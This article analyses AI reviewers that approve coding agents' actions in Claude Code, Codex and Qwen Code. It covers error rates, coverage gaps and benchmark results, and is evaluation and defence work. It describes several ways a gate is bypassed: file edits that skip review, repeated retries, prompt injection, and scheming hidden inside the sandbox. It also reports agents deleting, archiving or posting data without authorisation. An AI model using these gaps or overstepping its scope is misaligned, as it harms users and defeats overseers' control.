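# AI Reviewers That Approve AI Actions: How Wrong Approvals Happen and How to Measure Them

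## What an approval gate is, and why a wrong yes goes unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands or send messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Each use of a tool is called a tool call. Most tool calls are harmless, but a few can destroy a week's work, so developers put an approval gate in front of the risky ones. An approval gate is a step where the action waits until someone allows or blocks it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fixed rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides the rest.

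A second model increasingly takes that person's place. People who face constant prompts stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue, and nobody is available to approve actions when an agent works overnight. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic made model approval the default for new sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers an equivalent called Auto-review. The model that proposes an action is the actor, and the model that approves or rejects it is the reviewer.

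### An agent asked to clean up old branches

A branch is a parallel copy of a project's code that someone can work on without disturbing everyone else. Some branches exist only on an engineer's own machine, and others are on a shared server. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a single command to delete every match. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this case, which Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log. Anthropic thinks a gate should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the engineer may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

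With a gate in place, the branches are deleted only if the reviewer approves the delete command. The reviewer receives the engineer's request, the command, and whatever else the designers chose to supply. If it blocks the command, the actor gets a notice, usually with a reason, and has to try something else, such as showing the engineer the list of branches and asking which ones she meant.

The agent can also make the same mistake in code. It might write a script that deletes old branches every night and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that waits for review before anyone merges it. The reviewer reads the script and comments on its faults. The script hasn't deleted anything yet, but if the reviewer misses a bad pattern, it will run every night. Machine review of this kind is already routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et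 al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A verdict can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | Reviewer allows | Reviewer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable action** (deletes a finished branch the engineer named) | Correct approval | False block |
| **Action that should not run** (deletes colleagues' branches on the server) | False approval | Correct block |

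The miss rate is the share of actions in the bottom row that the reviewer approved. The false-block rate is the share of actions in the top row that it blocked. The approval rate is the share of all reviewed actions that it approved, including both right and wrong approvals.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, write the first two as formulas. For each action *i*, let *y* be 1 if the action is out of bounds and 0 if it is not, and let *ŷ* be 1 if the reviewer blocked it and 0 if it did not. Then:

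- miss rate = Σ *y*(1 − *ŷ*) / Σ *y*
- false-block rate = Σ (1 − *y*)*ŷ* / Σ (1 − *y*)

The formulas need a value of *y* that does not come from the reviewer. Yang and colleagues take it from a reference answer for each task, which defines which objects the agent may change. An action that touches anything else is out of bounds. When a reviewer returns no verdict, they count the action as blocked, because the products they tested block actions in that case.

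Other papers use different names for these quantities, and the same name can refer to opposite errors. Anthropic treats "dangerous" as the positive class, so its false positive is a harmless action blocked and its false negative is a dangerous one let through. Research on verifiers, the programs and models that mark answers as right or wrong, usually treats "correct" as the positive class. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 verifier studies, defines a false positive as a reward for a wrong answer, which at a gate would be a false approval. One verifier in the survey produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. It was lenient, but a reader used to Anthropic's convention would think it was too strict.

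The meaning of "precision" also flips. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the term for the share of accepted solutions that are correct, while for a code reviewer it is the share of reported faults that are real. In work on gates, "recall" normally means the share of bad actions blocked, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall.

### What each mistake leaves behind

A wrong block is hard to overlook because the actor cannot do what it set out to do and is told why. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also notifies the user, who can find the action in a list of recent blocks, approve it for another try, or report the block as a mistake. Anthropic also says that organisations can use a script to capture every denial, and that after several blocks the program offers to help the user describe which systems the reviewer should trust. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation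 describes a similar list of up to ten recent denials per conversation, and Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row.

Much less happens after a yes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a gate that runs a command provisionally and shows the reviewer its effects. If the reviewer allows the command, the actor receives the output "exactly as if the command had run without mediation". In the branch example, the server confirms the deletion, the agent reports that it has cleaned up the old branches, and the engineer reads that her request was carried out. The mistake surfaces only when a colleague looks for his work, perhaps weeks later. He then has to find out that an agent deleted it, and someone has to ask why the gate allowed the command. If the colleague had abandoned the branch, the approval was just as wrong, but nobody will look for the branch and discover the mistake.

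Users can miss wrong denials too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI give an illustrative snapshot of internal Codex use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent may act freely, and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found another way to continue, so only three reached a person. Still, an auditor can check every denial by reading seven cases, while finding a wrong approval means going through 713, nearly all of them presumably fine.

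The records needed to search for wrong approvals often exist. Codex, for example, keeps its review transcripts on the user's machine by default. But people usually have no reason to open them. Anthropic did review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, it found a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These actions ran either because the AI reviewer approved them or because they never reached it. The figure excludes wrong approvals in sessions that nothing flagged.

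The scarcity of known mistakes also limits what developers can measure. Anthropic used 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees to estimate how often its reviewer blocks harmless actions. It had only 52 examples of overeager actions, where the agent does more than the user would approve, for estimating how often the reviewer misses them. Anthropic explains that this set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52, or 17%.

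Companies that build AI reviewers therefore hear a great deal about false alarms and little about wrong approvals, and they have commercial reasons to fix the errors they hear about. OpenAI's code-review team accepted "modestly reduced recall" so that developers would trust the comments they did get, arguing that people switch off a noisy reviewer. Its formula for a worthwhile comment weighs the harm avoided against the effort of checking the comment and the harm of a false alarm. The formula covers only comments the reviewer makes, so it leaves out bugs the reviewer doesn't report. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since a reviewer that everyone has turned off catches nothing, but it favors staying silent over commenting.

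### Ten thousand actions, two gates

A gate's approval rate is close to useless for finding false approvals, though it seems like a natural way to monitor the gate because it is available from any log.

Suppose 10,000 actions reach a gate and 50 of them, a number invented for this example, should not run. One gate misses 17% of the bad actions, as Anthropic's did on its 52 cases. Another misses 93%, as the Codex reviewer did when Yang and colleagues tested it on tasks that leave out some of the limits on what the agent may touch. It approved 78 of 84 out-of-bounds actions. Assume both gates wrongly block 0.4% of acceptable actions, which is Anthropic's figure for real traffic.

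| | Gate that misses 17% | Gate that misses 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions approved | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Bad actions blocked | 41.5 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable actions approved | 9,910.2 | 9,910.2 |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Approval rate | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The second gate lets through more than five times as many bad actions, and its approval rate is higher by less than half a percentage point. (The example compares two error rates and does not rank two products, since the tests behind them differed greatly. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Anthropic's own gate on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 81% of the actions it should have stopped went ahead.)

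The reason is simple arithmetic. Write *b* for the share of actions that are bad, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-block rate. Then:

approval rate = *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

The miss rate affects the approval rate only after being multiplied by *b*, which is 0.5% here. With the false-block rate unchanged, a gate that caught every bad action would approve 99.1% of all actions, and one that caught none would approve 99.6%. Small changes in the false-block rate can outweigh that difference. If the first gate made no false blocks, its approval rate would rise to just under 99.6%, slightly above the second gate's, even though it would still catch 41 or 42 bad actions and the second would catch only three or four.

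A more informative measure is Youden's index, 1 − *m* − *f*. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that approves good and bad actions at the same rate. The first gate scores about 0.83 and the second about 0.07. Because the index subtracts both error rates, its value is the same whichever class a paper calls positive. However, it requires the miss rate, which can't be calculated from a log of verdicts alone because someone has to know which actions were bad. One way to know is to run a seeded test, which plants known bad actions among the rest.

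Trębacz and colleagues use the reviewer's 99.1% approval rate on real requests to measure how rarely it interferes with work. A reviewer whose few denials were all mistakes could have the same rate. They judge safety separately, on artificial dangerous cases, because ordinary internal traffic contains too few real ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

Counting denials does not reveal wrong approvals either. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto about 10% of sessions included at least one denial, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". That may well be true, but false blocks alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial even if none of the actions is dangerous, assuming the errors are independent. In the worked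 example, the weaker gate still blocks 43 actions, and about 40 of those blocks are wrong.

### The argument for letting a model approve

OpenAI argues for a separate machine reviewer because training and instructions push the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may come to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic says its reviewer matched or outperformed manual approval by people on every measure it tested.

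How much safety a gate adds depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls a gate that misses 17% "a substantial improvement" for someone who would otherwise let the agent run unchecked, but it is arguably less safe for someone who would have read every command carefully.

Under either comparison, a yes makes an action safer only if the reviewer is much more likely to approve good actions than bad ones. Separating the roles does not guarantee this. The full argument needs seven premises.

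1. **The reviewer sees the action.** The action has to pass through the gate in the first place, and the reviewer has to learn what it will affect. A reviewer that sees the delete pattern but not the branches it matches cannot tell whose work is about to disappear.

2. **The reviewer knows what is permitted.** The objects and operations that the user has allowed the agent to touch make up its authorization scope. "Clean up old branches" leaves open whether the server is included, and a capable reviewer can still guess wrong.

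3. **The reviewer responds to what it reads.** Its verdict has to change when the action changes from good to bad. A reviewer that approves both at nearly the same rate is rubber-stamping, however sensible its stated reasons look.

4. **The reviewer has no reason to lean toward yes.** Its training, its instructions or the way the request reaches it could tilt a doubtful case toward approval. Doubtful cases are the ones for which the gate exists.

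5. **The reviewer fails differently from the actor.** In the worked example, bad actions get through at a rate of 0.5% × 17%, or 8.5 in 10,000. That multiplication is valid only if the 17% holds for the mistakes this actor really makes. If the actor assumed that "old branches" included the server's, and the reviewer tends to assume the same, the true miss rate on such actions will be higher. When both accept the same wrong action and neither objects, the result is a false agreement.

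6. **The reviewer does not favour the actor.** A reviewer could recognise a fault and still let it pass because the work is its own or comes from a similar model. The question is a live one, since some products use one model for both jobs: in the tests by Yang and colleagues, Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code ran Qwen 3.7 Max as actor and reviewer alike.

7. **The reviewer has a known error rate.** Someone has to have measured how often it approves bad actions, on work like the work it now guards. A gate can be good without this, but its owner has no way to tell it from the one that misses 93%.

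## Which actions reach the reviewer, and what it is shown

A gate can only stop actions that reach its reviewer. Coverage is the share of consequential actions (those that change or expose something that matters) that do. The reviewer's view is the information it receives and must base its decision on, such as the user's request, the proposed command and the results of earlier commands.

An action that skips the reviewer runs just as an approved one does, so gaps in coverage add directly to the misses. Let *c* be the share of bad actions that reach the reviewer, and *m* its miss rate on those. Then:

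end-to-end miss rate = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

If only 60% of bad actions reach the reviewer, the other 40% still run, even if the reviewer is perfect. Developers deliberately send only some actions to the reviewer because each review adds delay and cost. Which actions are reviewed differs between Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic made it the default on most paid plans in August 2026 and said in October that most Claude apps would soon start new sessions in it too.

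Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains commands the user has allowed in advance and tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder. Actions in these two tiers run without review. Everything else is in the third tier and goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and launches of subagents (other agents that take on part of the task).

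Anthropic exempts project edits because they are routine and people can inspect them later through version control, which records changes to the code. This safeguard works only if the file is under version control and somebody checks the changes. The reviewer does learn about an edit if it leads to a command. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge what the script does. The reviewer does not check edits that take effect without a command.

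Users' own permission rules could leave a much larger gap in review. Someone tired of approval prompts may have allowed every command that begins with `python`, and a Python script can do almost anything. As of June 2026, Anthropic found rules of roughly this breadth in the settings of 43% of active command-line users. Claude Code suspends these broad rules while auto mode is on. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic warns that one of them can allow a destructive option the user did not anticipate. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends the narrow rules too, so the reviewer must judge nearly every shell command before it runs.

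The current documentation lists some exceptions. Edits to what Anthropic calls protected paths go to the reviewer even inside the project folder. Protected paths include the repository's internal records, the files that run when a terminal opens, and Claude Code's own settings. Commands that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, go to a person instead of the reviewer by default. In a terminal session, Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

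### What Claude Code's reviewer reads

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the reviewer flags an action, it reads the same material again and reasons before answering, and its second verdict is final. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

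At both stages, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and everything its tools returned. In the branch example, the reviewer would receive "clean up old branches" and the delete command with its pattern. It would not receive the list of branches the server returned, or any assurance from the agent that they all belonged to the engineer.

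Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Removing the tool outputs protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. A separate probe scans those outputs before the agent gets them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, take over the agent, and make it issue a command that the reviewer will approve without having seen the planted text.

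Anthropic compared this view with two alternatives. The reviewer did worse on the test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. The reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions of the three versions when it received tool calls alone, but it also blocked actions users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the set contains only 52 actions, so the ranking seems tentative.

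Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of hiding tool outputs from the reviewer. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that identifier in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reviewer needed both the outputs and a request that stated the limits. Adding outputs cut the miss rate on job cancellations from 60% to 4% when requests stated the limits, but when they did not, the overall miss rate went from 58% to 62%.

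Because so much else is removed, the user's messages strongly influence the reviewer's verdict. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences against agents with excessive permissions, reports a test in which the experimenters instructed the agent to make particular calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. They first put the instruction in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When they moved the same instruction into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is mostly by design, because a specific request from the user can override most of the blocking rules. Anthropic reserves a small class of "hard deny" rules for actions that even the user's request should not unlock. By default, these rules cover data exfiltration.

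A user's restriction can also go missing from what the reviewer is shown. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer is supposed to block pushes until the user lifts the ban. It finds the ban by rereading the conversation at each check, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that condensing can remove the ban and recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must hold.

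Anthropic has shown the reviewer more information since launch, partly in response to outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by adding context, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and also added new rules on handling data. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The test does not separate the effect of the added context from that of the new rules, and the attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

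Claude Code supplies some of the new information. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks what the repository contains and shows the reviewer the result, so the agent can't misrepresent the facts. The reviewer also now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that usually sits in the project folder. This addition has risks as well as benefits. Anthropic does not let auto mode load its own rules from a project's settings files, because a downloaded repository could contain rules that grant it permissions. CLAUDE.md can come with the same repository, and it gives its author some influence over both the agent and the reviewer.

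When the reviewer still lacks information, its designer can choose whether to risk a wrong approval or a false block. For example, a command might delete a whole folder named by a variable when the reviewer can't tell which folder the variable refers to. The reviewer should block that command by default until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it. This rule will cause some false blocks, but the agent can usually resolve them with one retry.

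### Subagents and repeated blocks

The reviewer's heavy reliance on the user's messages creates a problem when an agent delegates work. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the main agent asked for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. In the branch example, the reviewer could notice during this check that "clean up old branches" had turned into "delete these forty branches from the server".

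The reviewer then checks the subagent's actions one by one under the usual tiers. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer checks the whole history in case something the subagent read had hijacked it. This check cannot undo anything. If the reviewer finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

Claude Code also limits how many times an agent can be blocked before a person steps in. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for an outcome the user would not want. The concern is sound, because a reviewer that misses some bad actions is more likely to let one through the more times an agent tries. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of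 the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time. These figures are probably too high because real attempts resemble one another, but the chance still rises with more attempts.

The thresholds have not changed since launch, but their effect on unattended runs has changed. Originally, a run with no user to ask ended when it reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This prevents a few false blocks from ending a long job, but it also removes a safeguard from sessions that nobody is watching.

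### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI built Auto-review around the sandbox, where Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without review. By default, Codex has no network access there. When an action needs more access, the agent asks for an exception and the reviewer decides. According to OpenAI, these requests include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the designated folder, some calls to outside services, and visits to new websites. In the branch example, deleting branches on a server would need the network, so the command would go to the reviewer. OpenAI's documentation says that a person reviews these requests unless the user chooses Auto-review.

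The sandbox determines which actions go to the reviewer and limits the damage the rest can do, so reviewing only a small share of actions is less worrying than it sounds. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 720 of the 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, and most of the others presumably could not have done any harm. Some still could, because Codex can overwrite files in the designated folder without asking, and that folder may hold the only copy of a user's data.

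Users can also weaken this boundary by writing broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had rules that let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. Claude Code suspends such rules in auto mode, whereas OpenAI advises users to write narrower ones.

The Codex reviewer is shown more than Claude Code's. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the branch example, it could read the list of branches and perhaps check who had created them. It would also read the agent's explanation of why the deletion was fine, and any hostile text in the tool outputs.

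A test that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs doesn't show which view is safer, because most of the difference in results comes from the models taking the actions. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. With the gates off, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by about two thirds, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

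OpenAI's own figures are for the version it launched in April 2026, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. Besides the 90.3% recall on overeager actions, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of these misses are disagreements over the labels, but the drop shows how much recall depends on which harms the testers count.

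The reviewer also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, where OpenAI tested whether it would reject at least one action in a run. This standard is lenient for a gate, because a reviewer could approve the harmful step, reject a different one, and still get credit. The test also seems to show the reviewer every action, while in use the reviewer receives only those that cross the boundary. These recall figures therefore describe *m* in the formula but not *c*.

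Trębacz and colleagues therefore write that Auto-review should not count as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. A scheming model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's reasoning. In red-teaming, they also found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved.

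Codex handles repeated denials more strictly than Claude Code now does in unattended runs. It aborts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

Yang and colleagues describe a simpler rule in Qwen Code, which sends every shell command to the reviewer. The rest of the design closely resembles auto mode. The reviewer reads user messages and tool calls but no tool outputs, and a quick first stage sends doubtful cases to a second stage that reasons.

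### A stress test of auto mode

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues published the first independent test of how auto mode handles ambiguous requests. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 tasks in which an agent cancels jobs, restarts services, or cleans up stored files and branches. The user's goal is always clear, but the request leaves open which objects it covers, how far the damage could spread or how risky the action is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each one with a reference judgement of what the user had authorised. (Yang and colleagues, who later reused the tasks, say that a language model supplied the labels in this first study, which is some reason for caution.)

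The overall miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) came from two failures. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never went to the reviewer because they were edits to files in the project folder. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 it did receive.

By the formula, an end-to-end miss rate of 81.0% and a reviewer miss rate of 70.3% imply that about 64% of the bad actions reached the reviewer. Even a flawless reviewer would have missed the other 36% or so, because those actions never reached it. Sending every bad action to the existing reviewer would have lowered the end-to-end miss rate only to about 70%, so the reviewer's judgement was the bigger problem on these tasks.

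The reviewer blocked 29.7% of the bad actions it received and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Youden's index is about −0.02, so its verdicts gave essentially no information about whether an action was bad or acceptable.

The gap in coverage mattered most in tasks that required agents to clean up stored files, where 92.9% of bad actions were not blocked. The command-line program normally used for this was sometimes unavailable, so agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. They did this to finish the task, not to avoid review, but such edits fall in a tier that the reviewer does not check. Ji and colleagues conclude that auto mode relies on dangerous actions going through the shell, while agents routinely get the same effect by editing files.

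They also caution against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the difference to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". This is fair for the reviewer's verdicts, since the benchmark's tasks were ambiguous by design and Anthropic's 52 cases were not. It explains less about the actions that skipped review, because that depends on how the agent carries out an action, and an agent can edit a state file even when the request is clear. It is hard to tell from this benchmark how often agents do harm this way in ordinary work, because the usual program was sometimes missing.

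When Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer models, auto mode's reviewer missed 54% of the bad actions it received. This is an improvement since April, but the agent had also changed, so the two results are not strictly comparable. The exemption for project edits remains. *Shall We Approve?* describes file operations skipping the reviewer in an October version of Claude Code, and the current documentation confirms this for everything outside the protected paths.

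Later checks catch some of these edits. If an agent changes a deployment script to send secrets outside the repository, the reviewer should block the change when the agent tries to commit or push it. But this check misses edits to a state file that a running program reads directly from the folder, because they take effect without a commit or push. A user worried about particular files can write a rule that forces a prompt, but a person then has to make the decision.

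An optional feature called Code Mode leaves a different gap, because the reviewer doesn't check each tool call separately. The agent writes a program that makes several calls, and Anthropic sends that program to the reviewer once, before it runs. The reviewer has to work out from the code alone what each call will do.

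## What an approval is supposed to certify: permitted, safe or correct

A reviewer that sees everything about an action can still approve it on the wrong grounds, because it might be checking whether the user permitted the action, whether the action could do harm, or whether it does the job. An action can pass one of these three checks and fail another.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. Emily loses nothing important, so the deletions are harmless, but they are unauthorised because she asked only for suggestions.

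An action can be permitted but risky. A force-push, for example, overwrites the history of a branch on a shared server and can destroy other people's work, but an engineer permits it if she tells her agent to "force-push this branch".

| Case | Permitted? | Safe? | Job done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily's agent deletes promotions while preparing its suggestions | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent force-pushes a branch because the user told it to | Yes | Risky | Yes |
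| An agent asked to diagnose an error posts sensitive code on a forum from the user's account, then reports the right fix | No | No | Yes |
| An agent makes a requested code change that leaves the bug in place | Yes | Yes | No |

Correctness is mainly a matter for code review, and OpenAI trained a separate reviewer for it. Gates on tool calls deal with permission and harm. Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their permission by running four models on 286 tasks built from 44 documented incidents, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of runs, and in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped at similar rates whether the overstep would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). No reviewer checked the agents' tool calls, so these figures describe what a gate would face. Tasks without direct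 harm accounted for 36.6% of all the oversteps, and a gate that checked only for harm would have had no grounds for stopping those.

### How Claude Code and Codex combine permission and harm

Both products first consider whether an action is harmful, and use permission mainly to allow actions that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes the order in which Claude Code applies its rules. Hard-deny rules come first, and no request can lift them. Soft-deny rules come next and block destructive actions, such as force-pushes and production deployments, unless an exception in the settings or an explicit request allows them. The request has to describe the exact action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push. An individual developer's exception can also override her organisation's soft-deny rule, so the person who grants permission may be the one the organisation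 wanted to restrain.

The Codex reviewer rates an action on its potential impact and on how clearly the user authorised it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed when the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough user authorisation, and the policy denies critical-risk actions outright. OpenAI (2026) describes much the same arrangement in an account of how its staff use Codex.

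Under either set of rules, a reviewer could probably let Emily's agent delete the promotions without deciding whether she had agreed to it. This is defensible, because requiring explicit permission for every command would bring back the prompts that the gate replaced. But for most actions, an approval then means that the action did not look dangerous enough to need permission, and a user could easily take it to mean that the action was within her instructions.

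### When the reviewer misreads consent

Dangerous actions do depend on permission, which Anthropic's reviewer often misjudges. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the force-push, deletion or infrastructure change but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (the pull request), which does not mention force-pushing. Approval of a similar action earlier in the session could also mislead the reviewer, although agreeing once does not give standing permission.

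The reviewer's instructions already tell it to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix. Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewording the instructions further, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

This analysis rests on only about nine misses from Anthropic's test set. If the pattern holds more widely, making reviewers better at spotting danger will not help much with misses like these, because the reviewer had already spotted the danger.

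### Three reviewers and 143 out-of-scope actions

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of how Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code judge whether an action is permitted when the user's words don't make that clear. They ran each product on the 128 operations tasks from AmPermBench and on 244 banking and Slack cases containing planted instructions. They recorded every action that reached a reviewer and the verdict. They also had the Codex reviewer judge commands that changed something inside the sandbox, which normally run without review.

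The labels come from each task's reference answer and cover only whether an action was permitted, so an action can be out of scope even if it would do little or no damage. Three of the 143 out-of-scope actions could not have changed anything, and two of them were attempts to restart services that did not exist.

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The user doesn't mention who owns the files, but the reference answer covers only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting files that belong to someone else, and the reviewer approves.

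All three reviewers approved most of the out-of-scope actions they checked. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 (54%) and blocked 37% of the authorised actions. Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%) and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and blocked 31%. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the reviewers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. All the out-of-scope actions came from AmPermBench's deliberately ambiguous tasks, so these rates are not estimates for everyday work.

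Yang and colleagues then sent the same recorded requests to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in every case that reached the second stage, and a refusal counts as a block. The same change raised false blocks on the banking and Slack cases from 23 to 134 of 224.

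The researchers also built a common checking procedure, based on Qwen Code's, and ran nine models through it in ten settings. Miss rates for out-of-scope actions ranged from 29% to 87%. The setting that best separated these from authorised actions still missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Giving the models tool outputs and the current owner and status of each object left the overall miss rate almost unchanged, at 59% compared with 58%. With this information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

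These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's experience. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models did better in their evaluations, both at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. The results probably differ because the two teams used different cases. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. These rules limited the task to a certain owner, software component or environment, such as development rather than production. A better model can read a request more carefully, but it can't find a limit that nobody wrote down. Information about who owns a file doesn't help either, unless the reviewer is also told that the task covers only the user's own files.

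### What happened when the request stated the limits

To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues added one scope statement to each request, defining which objects the agent was allowed to touch. In a file-cleanup task, for example, the agent could delete only files that were in the development environment, owned by a user named alex, and part of a component named auth. The statement did not list the files, so the reviewer had to apply these conditions itself.

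The reviewers then judged the same recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% and 26% (two runs) | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs from the earlier figures because the researchers repeated the decisions. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so its individual verdicts are fairly unstable.)

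Both kinds of error fell for every product, though the fall in Codex's false blocks could have been due to chance. The reviewers became more accurate rather than just stricter, since a stricter reviewer would have had fewer misses but more false blocks. In the common procedure, the pooled miss rate fell from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced it to 2%.

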